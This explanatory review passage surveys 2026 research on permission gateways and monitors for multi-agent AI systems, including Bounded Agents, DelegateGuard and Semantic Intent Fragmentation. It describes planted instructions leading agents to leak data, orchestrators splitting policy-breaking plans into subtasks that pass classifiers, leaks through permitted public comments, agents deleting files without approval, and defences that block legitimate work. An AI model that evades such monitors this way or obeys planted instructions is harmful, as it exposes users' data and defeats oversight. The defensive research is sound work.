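In *Bounded Agents* (August 2026), Muruaga builds the narrowing rule into a gateway that every tool call must pass through. When a user starts a task, the gateway creates a signed record of four sets: the resources agents may use (R), the kinds of action they may take (A), the classes of data they may handle (D) and the combinations of actions they may not take (X). At each delegation, it combines the parent's record with the limits for the subagent's role:

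(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The first three sets can only shrink, and the list of forbidden combinations can only grow. Without that list, an agent with permission to read customer records and send email could email the records to an outsider.

Before each action, the gateway makes six checks. The examples apply them to the shop.

| Check | Example of a request the gateway would refuse |
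|---|---|
| Identity | A request from a program outside the recorded chain of agents |
| Scope, combinations and budget | An edit to tax.py when the parent could not edit it |
| Context | A request that reuses permission from yesterday's task |
| Approval | A deletion of customer accounts without a single-use approval for that exact action |
| Evidence | Any action while the audit log is unavailable |
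| Declared task | An edit to the newsletter during a checkout repair |

The first of two guarantees Muruaga proves is that a subagent can never reach a resource its parent could not. Each resource has a damage score between 0 and 1, and an agent can reach it only if the score fits within the agent's remaining budget. By default, each delegation cuts the budget's ceiling to 70% of the parent's. If an orchestrator starts with 0.9, its subagent gets 0.63 and the next agent down gets 0.44. With Muruaga's sample scores, only the orchestrator could reach a customer record (0.72), while all three could reach a shared team document (0.40). The proof assumes that damage the parent has already done counts against the subagent's budget, and that scores are consistent along the chain. The guarantee also allows a subagent the same reach as its parent, so the protection depends on how tightly someone sets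 the limits.

The second guarantee is that no sequence of permitted actions can produce a prohibited outcome. The gateway keeps a history of the session and refuses any action that would complete a pair on its list of forbidden pairs. This works only if the list includes, for every prohibited outcome, a pair of actions that the outcome requires. The gateway must also check requests one at a time, because otherwise two subagents acting at the same moment could each supply half of a pair. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list, the success rate of data theft in one benchmark rose from 0% to 39.9%.

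The main tests used InjecAgent and AgentDojo, two benchmarks in which an outsider plants instructions for an agent. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Attack | Benchmark | Without the gateway | With the gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft | InjecAgent | 100% | 0% |
| Direct harm | InjecAgent | 100% | 60.4% |
| Sending data or money out | AgentDojo | 75% to 100%, depending on the domain | 0% |
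| Destruction | AgentDojo | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulation | AgentDojo | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The gateway worked best against theft, which usually takes two steps. Most of the direct harm that remained came from single actions the agent had permission to take. Muruaga also tested 99 chains with two to eight delegations, and the gateway made the expected decision in every one. Muruaga wrote both the system and these tests, so the results mainly confirm that the software matches its design.

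The gateway also made Claude Sonnet 4.6 less likely to complete the user's legitimate task. Its completion rate fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve risky actions, and by 13.9 points when nobody could. The checks took well under a millisecond.

### How DelegateGuard ties permission to a purpose

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) attaches a purpose to each permission. The permission also specifies who holds it, which labelled data it covers, which operations and destinations it allows, and how many further delegations can follow.

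In the DelegateGuard example, a user asks an orchestrator to summarise a confidential contract, and the orchestrator delegates the formatting to a subagent. The orchestrator may send the data to the user or to internal systems, but the formatting subagent may send it only to the user. If a clause planted in the contract tells the subagent to send confidential terms to an outside address, DelegateGuard blocks the transfer. The orchestrator also couldn't create a subagent with access to that address, because it has no such access itself. DelegateGuard represents purposes as labels in a hierarchy, with formatting under summarising. It compares the labels but does not check whether an action serves the purpose.

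When a user cancels a task, DelegateGuard withdraws permission from the orchestrator and every agent below it. Otherwise, a subagent waiting in a queue could act after the cancellation. In five tests of this scenario, DelegateGuard blocked every late action, while a fixed list of permitted destinations allowed them all.

Tran-Truong and colleagues planted an attacker's instructions in 45 traces (short recorded tasks) and gave them to two small open models. Qwen2.5-7B proposed the attacker's action in 42 traces and Llama-3.2-3B in 44. The monitor DelegateGuard blocked all 86 proposals. The researchers acknowledge that any monitor that followed its specification would have done the same, because each attack needed a permission the agent had never held or had lost. The result confirms that the software works as designed and that these models could not be relied on to refuse.

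The protection depends heavily on the permissions granted at the start. When the researchers added one outside address, as a developer might for convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded.

DelegateGuard can also miss leaks sent to permitted destinations that outsiders can read. In longer conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, it reduced the number of runs with leaks from 38 of 45 to 9, and all nine leaked through public comments on a code repository. The researchers prove that a monitor that doesn't inspect content cannot prevent such leaks while allowing harmless comments, because it must make the same decision about a harmless comment and one that contains a secret. A filter that searched outgoing text for the secret stopped every leak in a related test, but it also blocked four of the five legitimate tasks.

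### Planted instructions and an agent's own choices

These tests measure how well a permission system contains an agent that is already trying to do something forbidden. They provide very little evidence of how often an agent would delegate a forbidden action without being told to. In the DelegateGuard test, the planted text gave the models instructions, so 42 out of 45 is the rate at which they obeyed an attacker. In Muruaga's AgentDojo test, the software inserted the harmful call after the model's first legitimate one, so the model didn't choose the attack. Measuring an agent's own tendency requires something like the checkout test, in which nobody tells the agent to break the rule.

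The blocking results transfer better, because both systems check a request the same way whatever prompted it. If an orchestrator decided on its own to give a subagent access to tax.py, either system would refuse. However, an agent trying to get around that refusal might find a route that its permissions allow. Tran-Truong and colleagues tried 26 further attacks, most of which stayed within granted permissions, and three leaked data through the public comments. The researchers designed those attacks themselves, so the set may not include what an agent would try.

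### Subtasks that pass one at a time

An orchestrator can also break a policy by dividing a task into steps that each look acceptable. *Semantic Intent Fragmentation*, a paper by Ahad, Hossain and colleagues for a 2026 AAAI symposium, describes a user who wants board members to see live customer account data on their personal devices. The orchestrator plans to extract the records, reformat them and publish them with an external refresh. Each step is routine, but together they publish personal data outside the company without the approval its policy requires.

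The paper's Fragmentation Score measures how well a plan's subtasks avoid detection when safety classifiers check them separately. If each classifier gives each subtask a risk score from 0 to 1, then

Fragmentation Score = 1 − the highest risk score of any subtask

For example, if the highest scores for the three subtasks are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, the Fragmentation Score is 0.7. Classifiers that block at 0.5 would pass all three. The plan can still break the policy, because no classifier connects the data that the first subtask extracts with where the third publishes it.

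Ahad and colleagues ran 14 scenarios from finance, information security and human resources, using OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b as the orchestrator. All 42 subtasks passed the two classifiers used for the score, so every plan scored 1. The researchers counted 10 of the 14 plans (71%) as successful attacks, with a Wilson interval of about 45% to 88%.

The researchers go too far in concluding that no better classifier for single subtasks could close the gap. The two classifiers were general content-moderation models. When they had a language model analyse the plans step by step, it found a violation within a single subtask in all 14 scenarios. A reviewer that knew the company's policy might therefore catch many of these plans without comparing the subtasks.

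The study's defence examines the whole plan before any subagent starts. A reviewer running on the small open model Mistral-7B must quote any policy clause the plan breaks. Fixed rules also track where the data goes. Data-flow tracking marks information as sensitive when an agent reads it, keeps the mark as other agents copy or reformat it, and raises an alarm if it reaches a forbidden destination. In the board's case, the mark would follow the customer records from the first subtask to the third. The study's rules rely partly on keywords, so they can miss a transfer described in unexpected words.

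### Whether the detection was complete

Ahad and colleagues report that the reviewer and the data-flow rules together caught all 10 attacks and raised no false alarms on eight harmless plans. Even if these results are accurate, the samples are too small to show complete detection. The lower Wilson limit on the detection rate is about 72%, and the upper limit on the false-positive rate is about 32%.

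More seriously, the reviewer helped decide what counted as an attack. A plan qualified only if the reviewer labeled it unsafe, so by definition the reviewer could not miss one. The study did not count the other four plans as attacks because the reviewer was uncertain about them, although another model had scored all four as likely violations. That model is not reliable either, because it flagged 5 of 14 requests that had been rewritten to comply with the policy.

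If all four uncertain plans were real violations, the reviewer caught only 10 of 14. The data-flow rules flagged three of those four, so the reviewer and the rules together caught 13 of 14, with a Wilson interval of about 69% to 99%. Without the reviewer, the rules flagged 9 of the 10 counted attacks, which is better evidence because the definition of an attack did not depend on the rules. One of the 10 is also doubtful because, according to the results table, its harm was visible in a single subtask.

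A convincing test would need many more plans, labelled by people who had not seen the reviewer's verdicts.

*PlanGuard* (2026) offers some independent support for reviewing whole plans. It used 100 plans for robots, half of them unsafe only because of how their steps combined. Seeing the whole plan helped a detector trained on complete plans, but not one built to judge single subtasks. But many coding agents have no complete plan to review, because they choose each step after seeing the result of the last. A running history like the one in *Bounded Agents* is more practical for them.

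### What enforcement cannot settle

A permission system can enforce an outcome rule for tax.py, but not the purpose rule that the accountant must approve changes to the tax calculation, because an agent could change a copy of the calculation instead. Muruaga's check against the declared task compares resources and kinds of action, which is too coarse to catch this. Of the 18 AgentDojo attacks that got past the gateway, 14 used the same kind of action as the user's task.

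Code can also do harm within its permissions, as the shop's altered release script would. Muruaga's gateway starts a new history with each session, so it allowed an attack that read data in one session and sent it out in another.

These systems also can't control what doesn't pass through them. When an agent calls an outside service, the service acts with its own permissions. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) points out that a parent can also look up data its subagent isn't allowed to access and paste the result into the subagent's brief without a permission check. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) restricts messages from subagents to their parent by allowing only data in a fixed format. Together with some further checks, this cut the success rate of planted instructions to 0.78% on AgentDojo and 4.25% on another benchmark, but the fixed format does not limit what the parent tells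 a subagent.

Enforcing a policy in the operating system covers more programs, but somebody still has to write the policy. In *ActPlane* (2026), an agent running GPT-5.5 wrote a policy for each of 361 workplace tasks, based on the task's description. The system failed to block 28 unsafe cases and intervened in 16% of the tasks that were already safe. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that researchers should report such false denials and the burden on users alongside the attacks prevented.

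Despite these gaps, enforcement can limit the damage when a reviewer makes a mistake. Chen and colleagues found that some deletion commands in Codex and OpenCode escaped the checks that should have sent them for approval. Codex's sandbox still prevented the agent from deleting files outside the project without approval. OpenCode had no sandbox around the shell, so its agent could delete those files without approval.

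Dantuluri and Sundi found the same benefit for delegation in a simulation. A compromised subagent could take all 8,100 possible actions when it received its parent's full permissions, but an average of only 1.5 when it received just the permissions for its task. The size of that reduction depends on the simulated tasks, which were very small. In the shop, auto mode's classifier might wrongly approve a brief asking a subagent to edit tax.py. The edit would still fail if the operating system denied access to that file to every agent and every program the agents started.
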